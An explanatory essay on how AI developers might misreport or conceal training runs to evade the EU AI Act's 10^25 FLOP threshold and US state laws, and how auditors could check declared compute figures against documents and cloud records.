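# Misreporting an AI training run versus hiding it entirely

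## The two kinds of evasion and how training compute is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out while training an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Since 2023, governments in the European Union and the United States have used this total to decide which AI models need the closest attention. A developer that exceeds a set amount, called the compute threshold, has to notify an authority and take on extra duties. The best-known threshold is in the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Under the Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is classified by default as a systemic-risk model, the class with the heaviest duties.

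An authority mostly learns about a model from the firm that made it, so a firm that wants to escape its duties can either declare the model with false information or not declare it at all. Auditors can check a declared number with documents and arithmetic, but to find an undeclared training run, they must first find out who owns enough chips.

Take an invented firm, Corvane, which has just trained a language model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth more than the EU threshold. It has four ways out:

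- It could declare the model with a false figure, say 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP.
- It could split the run on paper into two runs of 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP each.
- It could put a false label on the work, by presenting the model as a new version of an old one or by passing off the training as some other kind of computing.
- It could keep quiet about the run altogether.

The false figure, the split and the false label are all forms of misreporting, while saying nothing about the run counts as hiding it. Understating what a model can do is also misreporting. This matters because the European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute, even when its compute is below the threshold.

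### Counting the operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), describe two standard ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

FLOP is a number of operations, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip can do per second. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit numbers. No chip sustains its peak rate in practice, because it spends part of its time waiting for data to move through memory or for an earlier step to finish. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that the chips achieve, typically 20% to 60% for language models.

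Suppose Corvane used 7,000 H100s for 50 days, which is 4.32 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

7,000 × 4.32 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP

This calculation depends heavily on utilisation. The same chips running for the same 50 days come to about 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.8 × 10^25 at 60%. An outsider who knows exactly how many chips Corvane had and for how long, but not their utilisation, can't tell whether the run crossed the threshold.

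The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 comes from how training works. For each token the model first makes a prediction, the forward pass, which costs about two operations per parameter. Then it works out how each parameter should change, the backward pass, which costs about twice as much, so four. Corvane's model has 200 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens:

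6 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This shortcut suits a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should count only the active ones. The formula also leaves out the attention layers, which need more compute as the text gets longer, but the omission is small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%.

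My invented numbers agree far better than real ones do. Across 23 models for which developers had published enough detail, the hardware and parameter estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The study's proposal is to have developers report both and take an average. (The main text uses the geometric mean and the annex the harmonic mean. For two estimates a factor of 1.4 apart, the choice moves the answer by about 1%.)

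These margins matter a lot near the threshold. The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a trade-press report. An honest engineer at Corvane could underestimate by 30% and arrive at 0.84 × 10^25 FLOP, so the firm's false figure of 0.9 × 10^25 looks just like an ordinary mistake. A firm whose model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP could not explain a figure below the threshold that way, because it would have to leave out four fifths of the total.

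Firms can also disagree in good faith about which operations to count. Erben and colleagues would count whatever directly updates the final model's parameters, plus any work that depends on the model's state during training. They would leave out failed experiments and reusable synthetic data (training text written by another model). But recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Such choices can greatly change the total. When DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero, generating each move through self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took only about 10^11. A developer that left out the self-play would report less than a hundredth of the true total.

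### Why regulators use compute

The main advantage of a training compute threshold is that developers know early how much compute a run will use. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, points out that firms plan large runs carefully because of the expense, so they can estimate training compute before training starts. A run of 10^26 FLOP also costs roughly ten times as much as one of 10^25, so a threshold applies to rich developers and spares small ones. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable.

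The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it reads the Act. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. *Beyond Training* (2026) documents that current thresholds also ignore inference, the computing a model does when people use it. Yet a model can often do better on a task by using more compute on the answer.

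Heim argues that thresholds are hard to dodge because a developer that cuts its training compute will generally end up with a weaker model. *Beyond Training* cites work that disputes this and describes ways to reach frontier abilities below the threshold, including building on existing models and using inference heavily. A firm that does this and reports it truthfully has found a gap in the law without lying. Misreporting or hiding a run is a way to evade the threshold only for a firm whose training compute exceeded it.

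### False declaration and no declaration

Erben and colleagues identify two concerns for enforcers of the AI Act. A provider may under-report its training compute to stay out of the systemic-risk class, or it may fail to declare a large training run at all and so escape every obligation.

Misreporting a run and hiding it differ in how many duties the firm avoids and how much evidence it leaves for an auditor. If Corvane declares 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, it avoids only the extra duties for systemic-risk models. Its model is still general-purpose (the Commission's rough cut-off is 10^23 FLOP), so Corvane must keep technical documentation that covers compute, training time and energy use. The false figure has to be consistent with all of that documentation. If Corvane says nothing about the run, the authority has no documents to compare.

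Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make much the same division in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. They start from a framework that nuclear inspectors use. The owners and users of large AI clusters declare what they own and what they do with it. A verifier then has two goals, to confirm that the declared uses are true and follow the rules, and to confirm that nothing large is missing from the declarations. The match between the two schemes is only slightly reassuring, because Lennart Heim co-authored both.

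Baker and colleagues split the goal of finding undeclared uses again. Goal 2.A concerns undeclared work on a declared cluster, a group of AI chips whose existence and owner the authority knows. Goal 2.B concerns clusters that nobody has declared. Corvane's options fall out like this:

| What Corvane does | What the authority has on file | Goal in Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives too low a figure | The model, with a wrong number | 1: declarations are true |
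| Declares one run as two models | Two models, each below the threshold | 1: declarations are true |
| Declares half of the run and omits the rest | The model, with half of its compute | 1 and 2 |
| Says nothing and trains on a declared cluster | The cluster, but no run | 2.A: no undeclared use of known clusters |
| Says nothing and trains on an undeclared cluster | Nothing | 2.B: no undeclared clusters |

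### Where the line blurs

Splitting a training run over several data centres or cloud companies can involve a false declaration, no declaration, or some of each, depending on what the firm tells the authority. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls this structuring, a term borrowed from banking, where a customer breaks up a large sum so that no single transaction attracts attention. Splitting doesn't reduce the run's training compute, because the Act counts the cumulative total for the model, but each observer sees less of it. A single cloud company can fairly easily add up a customer's work across its own data centres, but companies that don't share records can't add up work split between them.

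Splitting also gets harder as runs get larger. Corvane needs two pieces to keep each below 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need more than ten, and each extra piece needs another cover story and probably another supplier.

Whether a falsely labelled run counts as misreported or hidden depends on what the law requires firms to declare. Suppose Corvane trains its model on a cluster and logs the work as inference. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, firms declare how they use their clusters, so that log entry is a false declaration. The EU's notification duty applies to models, so if Corvane never notifies the Commission of the model, the run is hidden from the Commission, however the work was logged. Passing the model off as an update of an old one is closer to ordinary misreporting, since the authority at least knows of a model by that name. Size also limits this cover story. According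 to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a summary from a digital-policy project, a developer that modifies someone else's model may itself become a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Hidden runs differ mainly in where they take place. If the run is on a declared cluster, the authority at least knows which chips are there, so it can calculate the most computation they could have done in a year and ask how the time was used. But a run may need only a small part of that year. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and at 40% utilisation a cluster of that size passes 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days. An auditor would have to notice less than three weeks of unexplained use in a year of otherwise legitimate work.

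At an unknown site, the authority has no upper limit on compute to work from, and it has to find the chips before it can ask about them. Baker and colleagues allow for an undeclared cluster inside a known data centre as well as one that stands alone. An undeclared cluster does not always mean that someone broke a rule. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, told companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 100,000 H100s. Corvane's 7,000 chips peak at 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, far below that, but they still crossed the EU's training compute threshold for models in 50 days.

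Baker and colleagues expect a rational cheat to choose the route least likely to be detected, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. They admit that this leaves out the cost of each route, and a secret data centre costs far more than a false number on a form. It also leaves out combinations of routes. Corvane could do part of its run as undeclared work on a known cluster and the rest at an unknown site, keeping each part too small to trigger a check. They suggest adding a buffer by setting the threshold for each check at, for example, half of the overall limit. If two parts add up to more than 10^25 FLOP, at least one of them must be larger than 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

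## What reporting laws require and punish

Corvane's four options break different provisions of the EU AI Act, and in some circumstances staying silent breaks none of them. The European Commission's online edition of the Act includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

### Notifying the Commission

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is in Article 51, which presumes that a model above it has high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, without a full new law. The July 2026 text still gives 10^25. In a review titled *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer engineer Ansari (2026) notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26. Corvane's run would be about an eighth of that threshold, so the firm would have no need to evade it.

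Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model crosses the threshold or "it becomes known" that it will. Since firms reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission then; otherwise, they should keep tracking compute for as long as they develop the model.

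Corvane planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so its notification was due within two weeks of that estimate. An honest firm might have planned to use less and overrun. At Corvane's pace of 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, it would have crossed the threshold on day 42 of 50. If it had not foreseen this, its notification would have been due by day 56, after training had ended.

In a short notification, the provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and describes how it reached that figure. Compute is currently the only ordinary trigger for notification (the other trigger concerns modified versions of systemic-risk models). A model below the compute threshold needs no notification however capable it is, although the Commission can classify it as a systemic-risk model on its own initiative.

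So the EU has no form on which a firm declares 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. To pass as a firm below the threshold, Corvane would send nothing and put the false figure in the technical documentation that Article 53 and Annex XI to the Act require. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sees that documentation only when it asks. Until then, its notification records are the same whether Corvane has understated the run or hidden it.

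The file is also weaker evidence than it seems. Annex XI lets a provider that doesn't know its energy use estimate it from compute, so if the compute figure is false, the energy estimate will still agree with it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep the file unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. A provider that openly releases a model and understates its compute could therefore leave the AI Office with no compute figure to check, although the Office would have the model's parameters.

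A firm can also misreport after it has notified the European Commission. Article 52 lets a provider above the threshold argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to the Commission, the argument should include actual or forecast benchmark results, and the provider carries the burden of proof. Safety measures don't count as grounds for leaving the systemic-risk class. A firm could report its compute honestly and still win this argument by making its model look weaker than it is. But the duties of the class apply while the Commission considers the case, and the Commission can reverse its decision if it accepted an argument based on misleading information.

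### Updates, new models and modified models

A false label works only if the law treats an update differently from a new model. For a firm's own models, the European Commission considers that a model begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities from a large amount of data. It counts anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model.

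Compute therefore adds up across training runs. Suppose Corvane releases a model that really used 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and later spends another 0.2 × 10^25 on improving it. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 crosses the threshold, so Corvane has to notify. Splitting one run on paper into two of 0.6 × 10^25 fails for a similar reason, because the provider has to count both if the second starts from the weights (the trained parameters) that the first produced.

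Calling a new model an update gives a firm no advantage on compute, because honest accounting would add the old model's total to the new one. But it can give the firm more time. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and the Commission applies this grace period to the whole life of the model. A firm that trained a new model from scratch in 2026 and sold it as a version of a 2024 model would be claiming a grace period it doesn't have. To test the claim, an auditor would have to find out whether the firm did a fresh pre-training run.

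Different rules apply when one firm modifies another's model. The Commission uses the one-third rule as a rough test of whether the modifier has changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly enough to become a provider itself. The Commission chose a relative figure because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

The one-third threshold allows a lot of compute when the original model is very large. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a modifier could use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP on it and stay within the threshold. Corvane's entire run would fit within that limit. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, and it could still decide that so much extra training had changed the model significantly. But a firm that misreported a new run as a modification of someone else's large model would have a plausible legal argument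 as well as a cover story.

If the modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses the relevant threshold instead. The limit on the modifier's own compute is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A modifier that exceeds the limit on a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission.

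### When a firm may lawfully say nothing

Only a "provider" has to notify, and the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the rules apply to providers who place models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, adds that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and that Article 2(8) excludes research and development before release from the Act's scope.

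A firm that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, tests it and shelves it therefore has no duty to notify and can lawfully keep the run hidden.

This seems to conflict with the two-week rule, because firms could not have a duty to notify before training ends if the Act doesn't cover pre-release work. The European Commission avoids the conflict in its guidelines by looking at intent. It expects notification from firms that are training, or planning to train, a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". That seems the better reading, because Article 52 plainly provides for firms that know in advance they will cross the threshold, and most training happens before release. But the guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point.

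The EU AI Act is less clear about models used only internally. Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts a firm that uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". That could mean the internal-use exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, or it could be a reminder that has no effect until a firm places a model on the market. Recitals are part of a law's preamble, so they guide interpretation but can't create a duty that the articles lack.

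Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis from an AI safety organisation, calls it "an open question" whether the Act covers models that companies use only internally, but leans towards saying it does. Firms usually build a model into a system with tools and permissions before using it internally, and under recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market once its maker puts such a system into service. On Apollo's narrow reading, the Act's exemption for scientific research would cover a model built only to simulate how a fruit fly walks, but probably not one that a company uses to develop products.

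The argument is plausible for a lab with staff in Europe. It is weaker for a model that engineers in California use on Californian servers, unless they send its output to the EU.

| What the firm does with a model above 10^25 FLOP | Must it notify the Commission? |
|---|---|
| Trains it in order to release it in the EU | Yes, before release, on the Commission's reading |
| Sells it only outside the EU | No, if the firm clearly rules out use in the EU |
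| Uses it internally to run a product or service for EU customers | Yes, the Commission counts this as placing it on the market |
| Uses it internally for its own product research | Disputed |
| Tests it and shelves it | No |

Suppose the AI Office learned that Corvane had an undeclared run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on day 45. Corvane could say that the run was research and that it had not decided whether to release the model. The Office would then also need evidence that Corvane intended to release it, such as a launch plan or a sales contract. Corvane could no longer use this defence once it released the model in the EU, because it would then be a provider with a model above the threshold.

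It may never expire if Corvane releases something else. The Commission lets a firm that trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, leave the larger model's training compute out of the smaller one's total. The firm could then keep its biggest run internal, perhaps lawfully, and release only the smaller model.

### What the Commission can demand, and what it can fine

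The Commission can start enforcement under Article 91 by requesting a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and a firm remains responsible for what its lawyers send on its behalf. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, a copy of the Act's text.

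*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't see what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases with prima facie evidence of an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Article 93 adds the power to demand corrective measures, up to withdrawal or recall.

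These powers are strong when the Office already knows the model and its provider, but they are less useful for finding a training run. A finished model may be hosted far from the chips that trained it. An Article 91 request also goes to the provider, not its cloud company, so the Office could ask Corvane for its cloud invoices but couldn't use that article to ask the cloud company for its copies.

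The Act's rules on AI systems, the products that firms build on models, go further than its rules on models. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates systems under its own supervision. Articles 91 to 93, which govern models, contain no such power. A firm that makes both the model and the system might still face an inspection over the system.

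Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for every offence by a model provider, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover exceeds EUR 500 million. If Corvane turns over EUR 200 million, its maximum is EUR 15 million, while a firm with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. This maximum applies both to infringing the Act, which includes failing to notify, and to giving false answers to an information request. The Commission has to show intent or negligence in both cases.

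So the Act doesn't punish misreporting more heavily than not reporting. It treats AI systems differently, with a maximum fine of only 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million for giving an authority misleading information, according to Mondaq.

The actual fine can still differ, because the Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. A deliberate lie might count as graver, but hiding a run for two years is a longer infringement than a false answer the Office catches in a month. Corvane would commit both offences if it failed to notify and then gave the Office a false figure of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and Article 101 doesn't specify whether one ceiling covers both.

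Misreporting a run and failing to notify the Commission of it differ more in what the Commission has to prove. For a false answer, it needs the request, the answer and good evidence of the true figure. For a missing notification, it needs good evidence of the true figure and must also show that the firm was a provider, which brings back the dispute over intent and internal use. Near the threshold, the 30% margin for honest estimates makes both cases harder to prove. Corvane's 0.9 × 10^25 falls within that margin, so even negligence would be hard to show without internal emails or conflicting records.

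If the Commission finds a model above the threshold that it was never notified about, all the systemic-risk duties apply to the provider from the day the model crossed the threshold. A firm that conceals its compute therefore accumulates breaches before it is discovered, including every risk assessment it didn't do. By contrast, if the Commission classifies a model below the threshold because of its abilities, the duties begin only when the firm learns of the decision.

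### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. In its notice on the change, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes informal compliance dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and formal powers as the fallback.

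The AI Office used its formal power to request information within weeks of its powers taking effect. Sources disagree on the date of the first requests. Mondaq's briefing gives 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely right, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the Office, he places the requests three weeks after the powers took effect, and 29 August was a Saturday.

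One set of requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues. The Commission also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties. It hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible, has reportedly confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models.

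Mondaq's account mentions no question about training compute and no provider under investigation for a false or missing compute figure. This fits what observers expected. Just before the powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office would probably begin with safety and security.

The choice of the 30 companies also shows which failures are easy to spot. Every provider has to publish a training-data summary, so anyone can see when one is missing. The compute total is in a private file. The closest public equivalent is the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date. A rival could notice that a strong model isn't on the list, but couldn't tell whether the provider had trained it with little compute or lied about the amount.

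Customers who build on a model can complain to the AI Office, which has also opened a whistleblower channel. The office may not have enough staff to follow up. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

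### Reporting duties in the United States

Executive Order 14110, issued by the US in 2023, came closer than the AI Act to requiring companies to declare training itself. It required them to report large computing clusters and any ongoing or planned training of models above 10^26 operations, whether or not they planned to release anything. A firm hiding a run above that threshold would have been in breach before the run finished.

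President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. Ansari argues that the order showed compute reporting was administratively workable, but concedes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if a firm tried to deceive.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and applies once a developer begins to train such a model. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Apollo Research points out that the law expressly mentions internal use, while the AI Act leaves it open to interpretation.

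California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report training compute or announce each run. The state may learn of a large developer's unreleased model only through the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that the developer must submit. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a false compute figure would violate this ban only if it misled people about that risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whether for a false statement or a missing document.

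New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10^26 level. The state's attorney general will be able to sue large developers for failing to file required reports or for making false statements. Here too, both violations carry the same maximum penalty, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. If an audit covers a firm's compute figure, the auditor could compare it with the firm's records. A run that the firm had kept out of its records would be much harder to find.

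Neither California's nor New York's law would apply to Corvane, whose 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is far below the 10^26 threshold. A firm that sells in both the EU and the US may therefore have to notify the EU of a model without having to report it to California or New York.

In April 2026 Ansari reviewed the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, where developers submit models for testing voluntarily. All three relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and none had an independent technical way to check that the totals were right or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. The EU's powers have grown since then, but they allow the Office to ask questions and examine models, and it still does not meter anyone's chip use.

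## Checking a declared figure against documents and cloud records

Nobody meters a firm's chips, so the AI Office can only check a declared compute figure against other evidence, such as the firm's own documents or its cloud provider's records. It first has to know which operations the figure covers, because a firm could honestly report different totals for the same project.

### What counts towards the total

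Under an annex to the European Commission's guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning, other post-training and usually the generation of synthetic data. They can leave out compute that only taught their staff something, such as exploratory research. Erben and colleagues proposed a count that differs mainly in how it treats synthetic data and combined models.

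| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including samples the firm throws away | Doesn't count if the data could train other models too |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Experiments that yielded only lessons | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
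| Training a reward model, which scores the main model's answers | Doesn't count | Usually doesn't count |
| Building a mixture of experts out of finished models | Compute of all the models | Compute of the largest model only |

Suppose another invented firm, Halden, used 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 1 × 10^24 on fine-tuning. It used another 3 × 10^24 to generate training examples, of which it kept the best tenth, and 5 × 10^24 on an early run that it abandoned. Under the Commission's rules Halden's total is 1.2 × 10^25, so it has to notify the Commission. The discarded examples count because Halden had to generate all of them to find the good ones. Under the rules of Erben and colleagues the total is 0.9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. An engineer who counted only the examples that Halden kept would get 0.93 × 10^25, and one who counted everything since the project began would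 get 1.7 × 10^25.

Halden could reach 0.9 × 10^25 by following a study that the Commission's science service published, while Corvane made up the same number. An auditor could tell the two figures apart only by asking each firm to break down its total.

A dishonest firm in Halden's position might describe a useful run as a failed experiment. An auditor can check this claim, because the exclusion covers only experiments that produced nothing except lessons. If the final model started from the "failed" run's weights, or trained on private data that the run produced, the run's compute counts. Saved copies of the model from each stage would show the link, if the firm kept them.

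Leaving post-training out of a declared compute figure matters more than it used to. Erben and colleagues put supervised fine-tuning, one stage of post-training, at about 1% of pre-training compute for Llama 3.1 405B. The Chinese developer DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of its compute budget for R1, a reasoning model, on post-training. A firm that declared only pre-training would have been almost right for Llama 3.1 405B but would have understated R1's total by about a fifth.

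Some compute is hard for even an honest firm to count. UltraFeedback, a dataset used to teach models which answers people prefer, draws on the output of 17 models, many of whose developers never disclosed their compute. The Commission wouldn't count UltraFeedback because it is public, but a firm that built a private dataset the same way would have to guess how much compute went into it.

The 30% error margin is also looser than it sounds, because the European Commission measures it from the reported figure and a provider only has to believe, in its "best judgement", that its estimate is that accurate. Under a strict reading, a report of 0.9 × 10^25 covers a true total of up to 1.17 × 10^25, slightly less than Corvane's 1.2 × 10^25. I doubt anyone could enforce a difference so small. The Commission also expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainty. Those notes may help an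 auditor more than the total does, since a firm that reports a false total has to invent reasons for it.

A model can have two correct totals for training compute. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the Commission defines this as the operations that directly updated the parameters. But the provider must use the wider cumulative count to decide whether a model belongs in that class. An auditor who finds a low figure in a firm's file should first check which definition the firm used.

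### The concordance check

The main test that Erben and colleagues propose for a declared figure is the concordance check, in which an auditor compares several independent estimates of the same run's training compute. Since the Commission accepts either the hardware estimate or the parameter estimate, the AI Office would usually have to request the inputs for the other. An auditor would then work like this:

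1. Ask for the inputs to both formulas, with the active parameters and training tokens listed for each phase.
2. Recalculate both estimates.
3. Divide the larger estimate by the smaller.
4. If the gap is implausible, ask for a detailed justification and make a third estimate, for example from the chips' energy use or the model's performance.

Llama 3.1 405B is a useful case because Meta published so much about it. With 405 billion parameters, the parameter estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

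6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the hardware estimate, the Commission puts the peak of an H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s. Meta's 16,384 chips therefore had a combined peak of 1.62 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and at that speed they would have needed 27 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Dividing 27 by the number of days the run took gives the utilisation.

Erben and colleagues hold up Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models as an example of good technical documentation, but they note that it omits specific training timelines. The calculation therefore needs a range of possible durations:

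| Days on 16,384 H100s | Chip-hours | Implied utilisation | What an auditor would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.8 million | 90% | Not credible, so at least one input is wrong |
| 60 | 23.6 million | 45% | Normal |
| 90 | 35.4 million | 30% | Normal |
| 200 | 78.6 million | 14% | The chips stood idle or did work that the firm didn't declare |

Any duration between 45 and 136 days gives a utilisation in the normal range of 20% to 60%. A firm that under-reports its compute but gives its true chips and hours will look like the last row, because its chips could have done far more computation than it declared. Hardware failures wouldn't explain such low utilisation. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

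The utilisation figure can make the hardware estimate a repeat of the parameter estimate. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens the cluster processes per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. If the firm puts that figure into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving the operations per token times the number of tokens, which is the parameter estimate. The two estimates are then the same calculation, so the auditor learns nothing from their agreement.

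To avoid this, the auditor needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' own logs. A chip's log covers everything running on it, so it can't separate training from another job that shares the chip. Logs can also be messy because hardware fails often, about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. That would save a lot of work, but an average is much easier to falsify than 100,000 logs.

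#### How large a lie the check can find

Erben and colleagues cite earlier work finding that honest hardware and parameter estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2. They treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance but don't specify how an auditor should interpret a gap between 2 and 10.

Suppose a firm uses 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run and declares 0.9 × 10^25. If it reports half its true token count but provides accurate hardware records, the auditor's estimate from the hardware records will be twice the estimate from the token count. An honest firm could produce the same gap, so the auditor can't conclude from the gap alone that the firm committed fraud.

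The firm's official figure might still be over the threshold. Erben and colleagues would set that figure at the geometric mean of the two estimates, which for 1.8 and 0.9 is about 1.27, above the threshold. The firm would have to falsify both estimates to stay below it, whereas one false estimate is enough under the Commission's rules, which let a provider choose its method.

A firm that uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP and declares 0.9 × 10^25 is off by a factor of about 56. At 40% utilisation, the real run would keep 100,000 H100s busy for nearly five months, while the declared run would take less than three days on the same cluster. No honest error is that large, and one accurate record of the chips or tokens used would expose the firm.

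Both examples assume that the auditor has at least one true input. If a firm gives false but consistent figures for chips, hours and tokens, the estimates agree and the firm passes the check. Erben and colleagues concede that their method can't detect this kind of fraud, because everything the auditor compares comes from the firm. To verify the inputs directly, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

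Some inputs are harder to falsify than others. Anyone can count the parameters of a model with public weights, and the AI Office can demand the weights of a private one. The token count is much weaker evidence because the weights contain no record of it, so the auditor has to rely on the firm's training logs. The chips and hours are the most promising input if the firm rented the chips from someone else.

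### What a cloud company's records add

A cloud company records which chips each customer reserved, and for how long, so that it can bill them. It also monitors network traffic and energy use to keep the equipment running.

Erben and colleagues would use these records to identify the type of work a customer did and to estimate the size of a training run. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough probably carried out a large training run. The chips' peak speed, the rental period and an assumed utilisation give a rough estimate of its size, and data such as the traffic between chips can give a more precise one.

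Either way, the result is only an upper bound on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used the chips for other things. If Corvane rented its chips only for the 50 days of the run, the invoices would imply a maximum of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed. The declared 0.9 × 10^25 implies 30% utilisation and the true 1.2 × 10^25 implies 40%, so an inspector couldn't detect the lie even from a perfect invoice.

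If Corvane had rented the chips for a year, the bound at 40% utilisation would be 8.7 × 10^25. Corvane could then claim that nearly all of that capacity went to inference or research.

The European Commission also had to guess at utilisation, assuming 50% when it estimated the compute of a small language model from a published figure of 370,000 H100 hours.

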